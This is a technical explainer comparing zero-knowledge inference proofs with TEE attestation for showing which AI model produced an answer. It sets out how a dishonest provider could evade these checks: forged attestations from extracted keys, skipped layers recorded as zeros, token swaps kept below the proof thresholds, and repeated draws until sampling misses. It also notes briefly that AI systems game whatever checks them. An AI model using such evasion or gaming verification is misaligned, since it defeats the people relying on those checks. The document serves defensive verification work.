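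FlashProve and Sable, both from November 2026, are far faster than zkLLM. Solberg compares the systems by dividing proving time by the number of weights and the number of tokens. zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight and token. Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 with Qwen2.5-32B, and FlashProve takes 0.56, counting only the weights that each token uses. Part of the gain comes from newer hardware, since Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100 and runs them faster. Sable also does less than zkLLM, because it does not hide the weights.

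| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion weights |
| GPU | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell |
| Text that one proof covers | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Answer tokens checked | One by default | All, with the random draws and the stopping point |
| Proving time | 223 s for a batch of 24 proofs | 92.5 s |
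| Multiple of ordinary inference | 72, or 94 at the heaviest load | 50 against its own engine, about 90 against SGLang |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB | 141 MB (134.8 MiB) |
| Checking time | 17 s on 24 CPU threads, 21 s on one | 19 s on one CPU core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Uses of one commitment | About 16.5 million requests | Unlimited |

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at the universities EPFL and MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. According to Pogorelec, it can run on one GPU with 80 GB of memory, plus about 290 GB of ordinary memory for the rest of the model. It processes about 110 tokens per second. A customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once and then one proof for each request. The commitment takes the provider 39 minutes, which is negligible when spread over 16.5 million requests.

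The limit on how much the commitment can be used matters only to a large service. At 223 seconds per batch, a single H100 would take almost five years to reach it, while a thousand would take less than two days.

Sable's proving time grows with the length of the text. One text of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds, while four separate texts of 4,096 tokens, the same total, take 253 seconds in a single proof. The difference comes from attention, whose work grows with the square of each text's length. The proof for the 16,384-token text is 362 MB, and one CPU core checks it in 40 seconds.

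Solberg estimates that, with the GPU rented at $2.50 an hour, the 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents and the 16,384-token proof costs 28 cents. These figures exclude committing to the weights and the roughly 24 minutes needed to compile the prover's programs the first time it runs on a new machine. Text length is also limited for now, since the prover ran out of memory at about 32,000 tokens on the 96 GB GPU.

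### Multiples of what?

The table's figures of 50 for Sable and 72 for FlashProve use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable has the lower overhead. Anthropic's team compared FlashProve with vLLM running the same model in 8-bit arithmetic on eight H100s, while Solberg compared Sable with the engine he wrote to serve its integer model. His engine takes 1.86 seconds for the test text, so Sable's 92.5-second proof takes 50 times as long as inference. SGLang, also in 8-bit arithmetic, takes a little over one second, which would make the same proof about 90 times as long.

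The relative slowdown also depends on how busy the ordinary server is. A busy GPU serves many users in each step and spends less time per token, so the same proving time is a larger multiple of the ordinary time. This probably explains why FlashProve's figure rises from 72 to 94 at the heaviest load.

The split between prompt and generated tokens has an even larger effect. Solberg's test texts consist of a long prompt and only 16 generated tokens. His engine reads the prompt in 1.3 seconds and needs about 37 milliseconds for each generated token, so an answer of 300 tokens would take about 12.5 seconds. If the prompt and answer still totaled 4,096 tokens, the proof would still take about 92 seconds, because proving time hardly depends on which tokens the model wrote. Proving would then take about 7 times as long as answering, instead of 50 times. On a busy server, the multiple would climb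 most of the way back to 50, because the engine generates more tokens per second when it handles many conversations at once. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model of the same size, Solberg's engine writes 27 tokens per second for one conversation and a total of 412 for 32 simultaneous conversations.

Sable's lowest multiple, 17 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, results from the engine's slow text generation with this mixture-of-experts model, which takes 201 milliseconds per token. The proof takes 41 times as long as reading the prompt alone.

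The proofs also cover different things. FlashProve's 110 tokens per second counts all the tokens the prover processes. If each proof checks one answer token, the GPU checks about one every nine seconds. Sable checks every answer token, in texts up to sixteen times as long. FlashProve's figure includes the work of keeping the weights secret, which Solberg has not yet built into Sable. A fair ranking would require running both on the same model, GPU, text and baseline, and nobody has published such a test.

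### Proving a few answers out of many

None of these differences makes it cheap to prove every answer. With Sable, proofs for 100,000 texts of 4,096 tokens would cost 6,400 dollars and take one GPU 107 days. A provider can instead prove a random sample. If a proof costs 80 times as much as an answer and the provider proves one answer in 1,000, proofs add 80/1,000, or 8%, to the average cost of an answer.

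Suppose the provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of those 100,000 answers. Each of the 5,000 false answers has a 99.9% chance of staying out of the sample, so all of them escape with probability

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

if every false answer in the sample fails its check. The sampling rate sets both the cost and the risk:

| Share of answers proved | Extra cost | Chance that all 5,000 false answers escape | Chance that a single false answer escapes |
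|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80% | Practically zero | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 2% | 29% | 99.975% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 61% | 99.99% |

With 2% overhead, about the same as a well-configured confidential GPU, sampling would fail to catch a provider with 5,000 false answers more than a quarter of the time. The confidential GPU would supply evidence for every answer at that overhead. Sampling therefore does not beat trusted hardware on overhead alone, but it appeals to a verifier who would rather not trust a chip maker.

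The sampling arithmetic holds only if the provider commits to its answers before anyone chooses the sample, and cannot predict the choice. Otherwise, it could run the promised model only for the answers it expected to prove. For example, the provider could publish a Merkle root each evening over the day's prompts, seeds and answers. A random number that nobody knew beforehand, and that the provider did not choose, would then determine which entries need proofs. A missing proof has to count as a failed one. Customers also have to compare the entries with the answers they received, because the provider could otherwise record answers from the promised model and send different ones.

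The provider doesn't have to store much. An integer stand-in for the model gives the same result every time, so the prover can rebuild the trace from the prompt, the seed and the answer when the proof of a sample is due.

If a proof checks only one token, and the cheaper model would have chosen the same token 90% of the time, nine out of ten false answers in the sample pass. Proving one answer in 1,000 is then only as effective as a perfect check on one in 10,000, and the provider's chance of escaping detection rises from 0.7% to 61%.

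An auditor who holds a copy of the weights can instead rerun the sampled answers, which adds at most 0.1% to the cost when checking one answer in 1,000. A proof costs about 80 times as much as a rerun, and the extra cost avoids having to give anyone the weights.

B cares about one conversation and would want a proof for each message. The high multiple matters less here than it seems, because the total is tiny next to a two-million-dollar sale. Even if each of twenty messages needed one of Sable's 16,384-token proofs, the proofs would cost $5.60 and take a little over two hours on one GPU. B would download about 7 GB and spend 13 minutes checking them.

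A needs to keep the agent's weights secret, but Sable's proofs would reveal them completely after about 950 such negotiations, and much of them well before that. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but by default it needs one proof per token, so a 300-token message takes about 46 minutes of GPU time and 5.6 GB. An optional setting avoids this by checking the whole reply together, but it tests each token less strictly. The published timings are also for texts of 1,024 tokens, which a negotiation would exceed after three or four messages.

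## Who and what must be trusted

Trusted hardware can give B evidence for every message with a few percent of overhead, but B has to trust the chip makers, the services around the chips, and anyone who can physically reach the machine.

TEEs serve people who upload data to remote servers they do not control, according to *TEE.fail*, the page of a Georgia Tech research project that broke several of these systems. A hospital might rent a server from a cloud company. The hospital chooses the software, and the TEE keeps the company's staff and programs out. The company has thousands of customers and a reputation to lose, and it gains very little by opening the server's case to read one hospital's files.

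In the pump sale, A chooses the software, owns the machine and has a two-million-dollar incentive to cheat. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the service provider that runs the machines must guarantee that the hardware's root key has not leaked. When A runs its agent on its own servers, A is also the service provider, so this guarantee comes from the firm that B suspects.

### What an attestation rests on

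*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, lists what a user still has to trust. The list doesn't include the cloud's own software, but B can check almost nothing on it.

B accepts an attestation report because its certificates lead back to a root key held by the chip's vendor. For an AMD chip, B must trust AMD to guard that key, to issue only genuine certificates and to have built no backdoor into the chip. The same applies to Intel and Nvidia for their chips. If a server has AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs, B must trust both companies, since a failure at either one could be enough to mislead B.

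B also trusts the vendor's firmware, including the program that signs the reports. According to a chronology on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD's processors used an insecure hash function to check signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode on an SEV-SNP machine. Vendors can usually fix such flaws with an update. The report lists the firmware version, so B can reject old versions, but B relies on the vendor to say which ones are safe.

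B can't interpret the measurements in a report without knowing which software produces them. Tinfoil publishes its expected values in a public log, and Nvidia supplies the values for its own firmware. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a Google brief of November 2025 describes comparing attestations for its private AI service with "internal reference values", a check that only Google can repeat.

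Some clients rely on an online service to check the attestation report. Cohere's software for Intel machines accepts a token from an Intel service, so those customers trust Intel both to build the chip and to check its report. Clients also depend on services that list revoked certificates. If a client proceeds when such a service doesn't respond, it will accept a chip whose certificate the vendor has revoked.

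Side channels are leaks through timing, power use or patterns in encrypted data. The chronology on Unmitigated Risk lists Downfall, which affected Intel's SGX in 2023, and TDXdown and Heckler, which affected TDX in 2024. HyperTheft, also from 2024, recovers a model's weights from patterns in encrypted memory. Attacks like this mainly threaten A, whose weights are secret. The greater threats to B are CacheWarp (2023), the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering, and any leak that exposes a signing key.

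Governments belong on the list as well, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. A government that could order a vendor to sign a certificate could make a false machine look genuine, and B could not tell that certificate from an ordinary one. A buyer of pumps in Ohio can probably ignore this risk, but it matters much more to a foreign state checking whether an American developer keeps to limits on AI development. A rival government would have little reason to accept evidence that depends on trusting American chip makers.

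Even if attestation worked perfectly, the serving software would still have to be trusted. According to the AMD primer, "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." If the server's code hashed the wrong copy of the weights, the hardware would sign the wrong hash.

The last assumption, and the weakest in B's case, is that whoever hosts the machine will not attack it physically. The AMD primer states this explicitly.

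### Broken hardware in 2025 and 2026

In the autumn of 2025, researchers disclosed three physical attacks on server TEEs within weeks of one another. A software-only attack on AMD servers followed in 2026.

| Attack | Systems affected | What the attacker needs | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | A device costing about $50 and access to the machine | Secrets from protected memory |
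| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Equipment costing under $1,000 and access to the machine | A key that signs SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Equipment costing under $1,000 and access to the machine | Keys that sign attestations, in some cases from fully updated machines |
| Milan attack (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan processors | Software only | The secret seed from which the processor derives its signing keys |

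SGX, Intel's older technology, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. TDX still depends on it, because the quoting enclave that signs TDX quotes runs inside SGX. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

The physical attacks all use an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the same design choice, deterministic memory encryption. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext while the key stays the same. An observer who cannot read a value can still see when it recurs, and enough such observations can reveal a secret. AMD's newest processors have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops other software on the machine from reading the encrypted data, but an interposer can still read it. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the TEE.fail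 researchers obtained keys from these processors too.

The result affects GPU attestation because B relies on measured software on the CPU side to check that the GPU is genuine and in the right mode. If A has the CPU's signing key, A can forge a CPU report that this software ran when it never did. TEE.fail used keys extracted from CPUs to pass Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads with no TEE protection, without having to break the GPU.

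TEE.fail lowers the price of the equipment needed for this kind of fraud from the roughly $170,000 estimated in earlier work to under $1,000. Even the higher price would have been worth paying to win a two-million-dollar sale. A would not have to tamper with the server that talks to B, because a key from any machine that B's software accepts can sign the false report. A vendor can revoke a key once it learns of a leak, but A has no reason to report one.

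According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, and both regard physical attacks as outside what their products promise. The AMD primer argues that the attacks confirm it was right to exclude physical access from the threat model. Nvidia responded that physical controls, together with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs. These replies are defensible for a hospital that rents from a large cloud company, but they don't help B, because A would run the physical controls. An article reposted by Wombatech (2025) partly blames exaggerated promises by companies selling TEE-based services.

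A new design could remove the flaw, but *TEE Anchor* explains that it would have to change the memory encryption engine inside the processor. A software update will not repair servers that companies already own.

The 2026 attack also undermines B's reliance on the firmware version in the report. An AMD processor derives its signing key from a secret seed and its firmware version, which is meant to stop a machine with old firmware from signing as an updated one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone extracted that seed from a Milan processor, a server chip that AMD introduced in 2021. Whoever has the seed can compute the signing key for any firmware version, including versions that repair the flaw. A could therefore forge a validly signed report that names the latest firmware. Refusing reports from Milan processors is sensible, but it protects B only against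 published attacks.

### Taking the machine out of A's hands

One remedy is to have a third party host the agent. *Attestable Audit* recommends one with no motive to attack either side, and suggests cloud companies because they run guarded data centres and often do not disclose their locations. A would rent a confidential virtual machine and start the audited agent there. A would then need help from the cloud company's staff to forge a report from that machine.

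B now has to trust the cloud company, which seems much safer than trusting A. But the cloud company could use the same physical attacks to take A's weights, and A cannot accept this arrangement if it won't let its weights leave its own building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the two highest security levels in a RAND report on securing model weights call for TEEs that include protection against physical attack. The 2025 results suggest that today's server processors do not offer this protection.

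Renting a machine in a guarded building is not enough by itself, because the attestation does not show where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an operator can produce a valid attestation while secretly running the workload on hardware it can physically reach. For example, A could rent a cloud server, show B the contract, and sign reports with a key taken from a machine in its own basement.

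*Proof of Cloud* proposes to tie the virtual machine's report to a second piece of evidence from a security chip in the same physical machine. B would accept the report only if both refer to a machine that the cloud company vouches for. In a simpler version, the cloud company keeps a list of the processors in its buildings. Either way, B depends on the company's records. If a retired server stays on the list, A could buy it from a second-hand dealer.

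B could also require the same answer from an Intel machine and an AMD machine, at twice the cost. A stolen Intel root key or a bug in AMD's firmware would then not be enough alone to fake the evidence. This adds little protection against a physical attacker, since TEE.fail defeated both companies' processors with the same kind of equipment. It also adds little against the American government, which has authority over both companies. Combining an attestation with a zero-knowledge proof gives more independent evidence, because reading a server's memory traffic doesn't help an attacker forge the proof.

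### What a proof rests on

With a proof, B relies on having the right commitment, on some mathematical assumptions, and on the programs working as their designers intended, no matter who owns the machine.

Solberg lists three things that Sable's verifier has to trust: the public registry of commitments and constants, the verifier's own tokenizer, and its own nonce. For an open model, anyone can recompute the registry's entries from the published weights.

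A secret model requires one more assumption. Solberg's soundness theorem assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. If some did not, sums could exceed the prime, and a false result could pass as a true one. Anyone can check an open model's weights, but A's are secret, so when A publishes the commitment, it would have to prove that they are all in range. Song's design includes a proof of this general kind, which A would make only once.

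#### Mistakes in the hashing

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces B's random choices with the hash of everything that A has sent so far. If a programmer leaves something out of that hash, the protection can vanish. Recall the small matrix product whose correct entries are 19, 22, 43 and 50, where a check at row 2 and column 3 gives

2×19 − 3×22 − 4×43 + 6×50 = 100

If the program hashes the commitment and the prompt but omits the claimed product, A knows that the check will use row 2 and column 3 before it has to state the product. A can then raise 43 to 46 and 50 to 52. The first change subtracts 12 from the result of the check and the second adds 12, so the result is still 100, and A can carry out every later step honestly. In a correct program, the new entries would change the hash and therefore the row and column.

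Experienced programmers have made this mistake. In 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits reported errors of this type in several public proof libraries. Sable's program hashes each of the prover's messages together with its length. Without the lengths, the messages "12" and "3" would hash to the same value as "1" and "23", and A could later claim to have sent either pair.

The security arguments for even a correct program rely on the idealisation that the hash function returns truly random numbers. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked a standard protocol called GKR, which Sable uses for its lookups. They showed that, whichever hash function the system used, a prover could get a false result accepted for a calculation built to compute that hash function itself. However, the attack needs a calculation designed for the purpose, and if the architecture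 is fixed, A can choose only the weights. B therefore has good reason to insist that somebody other than A supply the architecture and constants.

Hash-based systems also rely on a result about Reed–Solomon codes to determine how many places they must open to catch a false commitment. Solberg's error estimate for Sable uses only proven bounds. Some faster systems open fewer places by assuming a stronger, unproven bound.

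#### Mistakes in the circuit

A proof system checks a list of conditions, often called a circuit, and a missing condition lets false results through. In the earlier softmax table, distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 from the highest score have shares of 8, 3, 1 and 0, so tokens with scores of 20, 19 and 19 should get shares of 8, 3 and 3. The table stops A from giving a highest score that is too low.

A could still overstate the highest score. If A claims that it is 22, the distances become 2, 3 and 3. All three are in the table, and the shares become 1, 0 and 0. All attention now goes to the first token, and the proof passes. To prevent this, the circuit must also check that at least one token has a distance of zero.

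Ordinary testing would never find the gap, because an honest prover always gives the true highest score. The tester has to try to cheat. Song ran 14 kinds of cheating attempt against the FlashProve-Next program, which rejected all of them, but this only covers the tricks Song thought of. Solberg gives a more general argument, a proof on paper that each step of the calculation has exactly one output that satisfies the conditions. With the check missing, the softmax step would have had several such outputs, so the paper proof could not have been completed.

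Bugs in the verifier's program are the most dangerous for B, since a verifier that skips a check accepts proofs it should reject. B does not need to trust the prover's program, which belongs to A, because a correct verifier will reject any bad proofs it produces. Bugs in the prover's program are a greater risk to A. For example, a program that reused the random numbers that mask the weights could leak the weights without making any proof invalid.

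### What FlashProve's Lean proofs cover

Researchers increasingly guard against such mistakes with Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a small program, the kernel, can check step by step. FlashProve states and proves three properties of its protocol in Lean. An honest provider can always make a valid proof (completeness), a false statement passes only with negligible probability (soundness), and the proof reveals nothing about the weights (zero knowledge).

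The team also wrote a verifier in Lean. According to Pogorelec, Lean establishes that this verifier accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. It runs slowly, so users would normally run the faster C++ verifier. Nobody has proved the C++ verifier correct, but it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof.

| Part of FlashProve | Evidence that it is correct |
|---|---|
| The protocol | Proofs in Lean |
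| The Lean verifier | A proof in Lean that it accepts only what the soundness theorem covers |
| The C++ verifier | Agreement with the Lean verifier on test proofs |
| The prover | Tests and ordinary review |

Two programs can agree on thousands of test proofs and still disagree on an unusual one that an attacker has carefully built. For a single disputed answer, B or an arbitrator can avoid this problem by running the slow verifier, but they would still have to trust the compiler that turns the Lean program into executable code.

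Anthropic also warns that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code) and does not promise that they match. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they mean what people think they mean. The team supplies an interactive tool to help with this.

The size of FlashProve makes it harder to judge, but people need to read only the definitions and the final theorems, because Lean's kernel checks the proofs. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, a Chinese news report, Lean files make up 95.2% of the repository and come to nearly 400 MB, which would fill more than 100,000 printed pages. 杨 also reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did most of the work, from drafting the paper to writing and testing the code.

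Mathematicians faced the same question of how far to trust Lean code in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, concludes that Lean code carries an important signal but that AI-written code needs some tests first, which in many cases nobody has yet carried out systematically. The post disagrees both with people who take any paper with Lean code to be correct and with those who dismiss the code because Lean's kernel has had a soundness bug and may have more, and because AI systems look for ways to game whatever checks them. The same caution applies to FlashProve, whose Lean code is largely AI-written.

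In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Rahul Dalal, one of FlashProve's builders, describes a smaller experiment of the same kind. His company, Succinct, had announced VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to hash-based proof systems and relies on thirty pages of new arguments. Dalal reports that Claude wrote the main theorems and their proofs in Lean. He calls the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but says it doesn't replace a thorough expert review.

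A Lean proof establishes a theorem only from its stated assumptions. FlashProve-Next has 28 Lean modules, with no proof steps left blank and no axioms beyond the standard ones. Song marks every claim in the paper as proved in Lean, proved on paper, assumed, measured, estimated or open. The open claims include zero knowledge for the newest and fastest version of the prover.

Song's soundness theorem also allows more than B might expect. At the default setting, it covers only answers in which at least half of the computation or half of the tokens break the rules. A provider that ran the audited agent honestly and then swapped a few words in each answer would stay below the threshold, and A needs to change only a word or two to deny a defect. Checking the proof in Lean does not reveal this gap, because the theorem is true. According to Song, lowering the thresholds from a half to a tenth takes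 2,073 random samples per proof instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

Researchers have also begun to check the code itself instead of protocols. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) connects programs written in Rust, a common language for proof systems, to specifications in Lean. It uses ArkLib, an open library that contains Lean versions of sumcheck and several other protocols. If somebody did the same for FlashProve's C++ verifier, everyday users would no longer depend on test proofs.

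### Elliptic curves, hashes and the warnings of December 2026

Attestation reports use elliptic-curve signatures. AMD signs its reports with ECDSA P-384, and Intel and Nvidia use signatures from the same family. The private key is a secret number, and the public key is a point on a curve that is easy to compute from that number. The signatures are secure only if nobody can work backward from the point to the number, which a large quantum computer could do.

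Some proof systems rest on the same kind of assumption, and others need only hash functions:

| Evidence | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Nvidia attestations | Elliptic-curve signatures, and hash functions for the measurements |
| Groth16, zkLLM | Elliptic curves |
| NanoZK | Discrete logarithms, which are also what elliptic curves rely on |
| FlashProve | The hash function BLAKE2 |
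| Sable | The hash functions BLAKE3 and SHA-256 |

This difference became more pressing in early December 2026. US officials urged a faster switch to new cryptography because of unpublished discoveries about the methods now in use, but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discoveries and said they were separate from the results on lattice cryptography Anthropic had published that week.

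Since the discoveries are unpublished, outsiders cannot tell which systems they weaken or by how much. But officials mainly want to move away from elliptic curves and the older RSA method, so these are probably the systems affected. The hash functions behind FlashProve and Sable do not have the structure that attacks on elliptic curves exploit, and the replacement standards use hash functions freely.

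If elliptic-curve signatures did fail, attestation would fail more severely than it did with TEE.fail. A would no longer need an interposer, or even a server of the right type. The vendors publish the public keys of their root certificates, so A could compute a private key from one of them and certify any machine. Attestations that B had stored would also lose their value, since an arbitrator could not tell an old report from one that A had made the previous week. B can protect its stored reports with little effort by placing a hash of each one in a public log on the day it arrives, because a forger could not later insert an earlier entry.

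Replacing the signatures will take time, because the signing keys come from secrets inside the chips, and a new method needs at least new firmware and possibly new chips. The likely replacement, a US standard called ML-DSA, relies on a different kind of mathematical problem, involving lattices. Anthropic's results of 30 November include a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. The US standards agency NIST assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

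Proof systems based on elliptic curves would fail just as badly, but their users could switch faster than hardware owners. These users would need only new software, a new commitment, and evidence that the new commitment contains the same weights as the old one.

According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), Anthropic says FlashProve has post-quantum security because it relies on hash functions. Quantum computers speed up plain searching, cutting the number of steps to roughly its square root. Forging a Sable proof by repeated attempts would take about 2¹⁰³ tries on an ordinary computer and, by this rough estimate, about 2⁵¹ sequential tries on a quantum computer. That is far beyond any existing machine, and opening more places in each proof would raise the number.

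Even when a proof needs only hash functions, the verifier usually relies on elliptic-curve or RSA signatures too. B probably downloaded A's commitment over an ordinary encrypted web connection, which uses such signatures to show that the site is genuine. Someone who could forge them could send B the retuned agent's commitment without breaking the proof system. To guard against this, B should get the commitment in January from both A's site and the auditor, preferably on paper from the auditor, and keep it for as long as the pump is in use.

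## Whether the model proved is the model served

Even if B has the right commitment and a valid proof, the proof can be about a different model from the one that wrote A's message. Companies serve language models in floating-point arithmetic, but proof systems work in whole numbers, so the prover usually runs a copy of the model converted to whole numbers.

### Why floating-point inference has no single right answer

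The claim y = F(W, x, r) assumes that the weights, the input and the seed fully determine the answer. On an ordinary server they don't, because the batch size and the GPU's software also affect the rounding of sums. Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, when no random draw takes place.

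The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change the output when two tokens' scores nearly tie. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring numbers between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart. If the audited agent gives "rarely" a score of 5.00 and "never" a score of 4.99, both become 5.00 in this format. A different order of additions could leave "never" one step higher, at about 5.03, and greedy decoding would then pick it. Every later pass reads that word, so the rest of the message can be entirely different.

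Most proof systems avoid the problem by proving an integer stand-in, in which the inputs determine every rounding step.

A then has two options. It can serve the stand-in, which lets it prove every honest answer, and customers get the stand-in's quality. Or it can serve the floating-point model and prove the stand-in's calculation, but then it cannot prove an honest answer when the two models pick different tokens.

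### What exactness costs

Solberg compared the stand-in for Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit original on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. Their top choices for the next token agreed at 86.3% of positions, and the stand-in's perplexity was 8.3% higher. About a third of the gap came from storing queries and keys in 8 bits. Attention compares these numbers to decide which earlier tokens matter.

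With agreement at 86.3% of positions, two answers would soon differ. If the mismatches were spread evenly, the first ten tokens would all agree only 23% of the time. Models usually predict their own text with more confidence than Wikipedia's, so real answers probably match for longer. Different wording also isn't necessarily worse. On two Qwen3 models, the stand-ins scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Solberg had also found a better way to divide the available precision between queries and keys, which adds no work to the proof. It removed 53% of the perplexity gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23% for Qwen3-32B.

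That is a small loss for a customer who wants good answers. B, however, needs to know whether the agent still discloses defects, and an exam average shows very little about that. Solberg states that Sable's proof does not involve the 16-bit original. If the auditor tested the original and A serves the stand-in, B gets a valid proof about a model that nobody audited. This is easy to fix. The conversion program is deterministic, so the auditor can run it, check that the resulting integers match A's, and test the stand-in.

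FlashProve's test on Llama 4 Maverick used three versions of the model. The prover used an integer function built from a third party's 4-bit release, the speed comparison used an 8-bit server, and the accuracy comparison used the 16-bit model. Solberg reports that FlashProve's top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. These rates are lower than Sable's 13.7%, but the models differ, and Anthropic's team ran no task benchmark to show whether the token differences affect the quality of the answers.

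Anthropic describes such proofs as showing that a response came from the model the provider committed to. This is accurate if the customer understands which model that is. The prototype commits to a 4-bit version, the kind of copy a dishonest seller would substitute. A provider using FlashProve in production would have to advertise that version or commit to a better one.

### One token or the whole answer

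By default, a FlashProve proof takes a window of 1,024 tokens as given and checks only that the next token is the one greedy decoding would choose. If A sends a 300-token message and proves only the last token, the retuned agent could have written the other 299, because the proof treats them as input. B therefore needs a proof for every token.

FlashProve's optional policy checks every token of a stored reply at once, using a looser criterion than greedy choice. Some tolerance for mismatches is hard to avoid if the provider serves the 16-bit model. If mismatches occurred independently at 6.8% of positions, a 300-token reply would match the stand-in model used in the proof at every position less than once in a billion times. Real mismatches cluster where the model is unsure, so full agreement is more likely than that, but a strict test would still reject many honest replies.

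The slack also lets A send whichever token it prefers when two tokens both satisfy the criterion. For example, if "rarely" and "never" both satisfy it in a sentence about how often the seal fails, the proof does not stop A from choosing "never".

Neither policy shows how A sampled its tokens. Solberg says that FlashProve does not check sampling, whereas Song describes its decoding as greedy or fixed-seed. On Solberg's account, an agent running at a temperature above zero will often send a token that the default policy rejects. The looser criterion may accept the token, but it does not show that the agent sampled it at random.

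If A cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still verifies. Under greedy decoding, B can rule this out by also asking for a proof that the next token is the end-of-answer marker. A cannot produce that proof if the audited agent would have gone on to write "except below freezing".

### Checking the real arithmetic within rounding limits

Song, an independent researcher, designed FlashProve-Next to prove the floating-point calculation itself. (Anthropic's FlashProve is a separate system, despite the name.) It works as follows:

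1. A publishes a hiding commitment to its configuration, including the weights in the exact bits that it serves and a rounding limit for each kind of operation.
2. While the model answers, extra code in the server records the inputs and outputs of each matrix multiplication and attention step.
3. After the answer, the prover commits to these records. A hash of everything so far selects the blocks of computation and the tokens to check, and blocks that take more computing are more likely to come up.
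4. For each selected block, the proof recalculates the output from the recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output lies within the rounding limit.

Each check starts afresh from A's recorded inputs, so rounding errors do not pile up from layer to layer.

The limits must depend on the numbers involved. Suppose a calculation adds 1,000 and −999 to get 1. Rounding the inputs to bfloat16 can change each term by up to one part in 256, and the sum by nearly 8. A fixed tolerance such as 1% of the result could therefore reject an honest calculation. Song instead derives each limit from the sizes of the terms before they cancel.

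#### What the proof states

A FlashProve-Next proof shows that the provider holds a record of a calculation that is consistent with the committed configuration and produced this answer to this request. It also shows that the share of computation outside the rounding limits and the share of generated tokens that break the sampling rule are each below a public threshold, which is one half by default.

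The proof shows that A holds such a record, but Song notes that it does not show which GPU computed what. A could therefore have the retuned agent write the message and the audited agent only read it, the same trick that defeats activation fingerprints. Only tokens the audited agent would not have chosen count against A, and a lightly retuned agent agrees with the original on most tokens.

The default suits the cheating Song has in mind, where sellers try to save money by serving a cheaper model, because that makes nearly every block wrong. In tests with Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights, using an 8-bit copy of the same weights put 68% of the computation outside the limits. When Song compared only the outputs of whole layers, the figure was only 3.3%, so the system records every matrix multiplication.

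A provider could nearly defeat the original method by skipping every second layer and recording zeros as the inputs to the skipped work. Zero times any weight is zero, so the skipped work passes each separate check. This saved 38% of the computation, while only about 0.01% of the computation failed the checks. Song now counts a piece of work as bad if anything that fed into it, up to three steps back, was bad, which raises the failing share to 99%. The largest proof published so far traces back only one step.

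Long texts leave another gap. At 32,768 tokens, most of the computation goes into attention, and many attention weights are almost zero. A provider that knew exactly which ones to drop could skip 52% to 55% of the work and stay within the limits. Recording one more number for each attention head cuts this to between 33% and 37%. These are upper bounds, because a real provider would have to guess which weights were negligible.

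#### How tight the threshold can be

At the default threshold, the proof takes 105 samples from each of three pools: the computation on the input, the computation on the answer, and the choice of tokens. If half of a pool is false, all 105 samples miss the false part with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would succeed with probability 2⁻⁴¹, below the target of 2⁻⁴⁰.

Lower thresholds need more samples. The last column of the table follows from the sample counts, and it applies to a 300-token message in which A has replaced two tokens:

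| Threshold | Samples in all three pools | Proving work | Chance that two false tokens escape one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 | 50% |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 times | 25% |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 times | 11% |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 times | 1% |

The guarantee allows any share of false tokens below the threshold, but B is better protected when that share is close to the threshold. If 49% of the tokens are false, all 105 token samples miss them about once in 2¹⁰² attempts, so A would never get a proof. If only two tokens are false, the samples miss them half the time. When the first attempt fails, A can change a random value in its commitment and draw new samples, and it doesn't have to build a proof until the samples miss the false tokens. Even at the 10% threshold, about a hundred draws should be enough.

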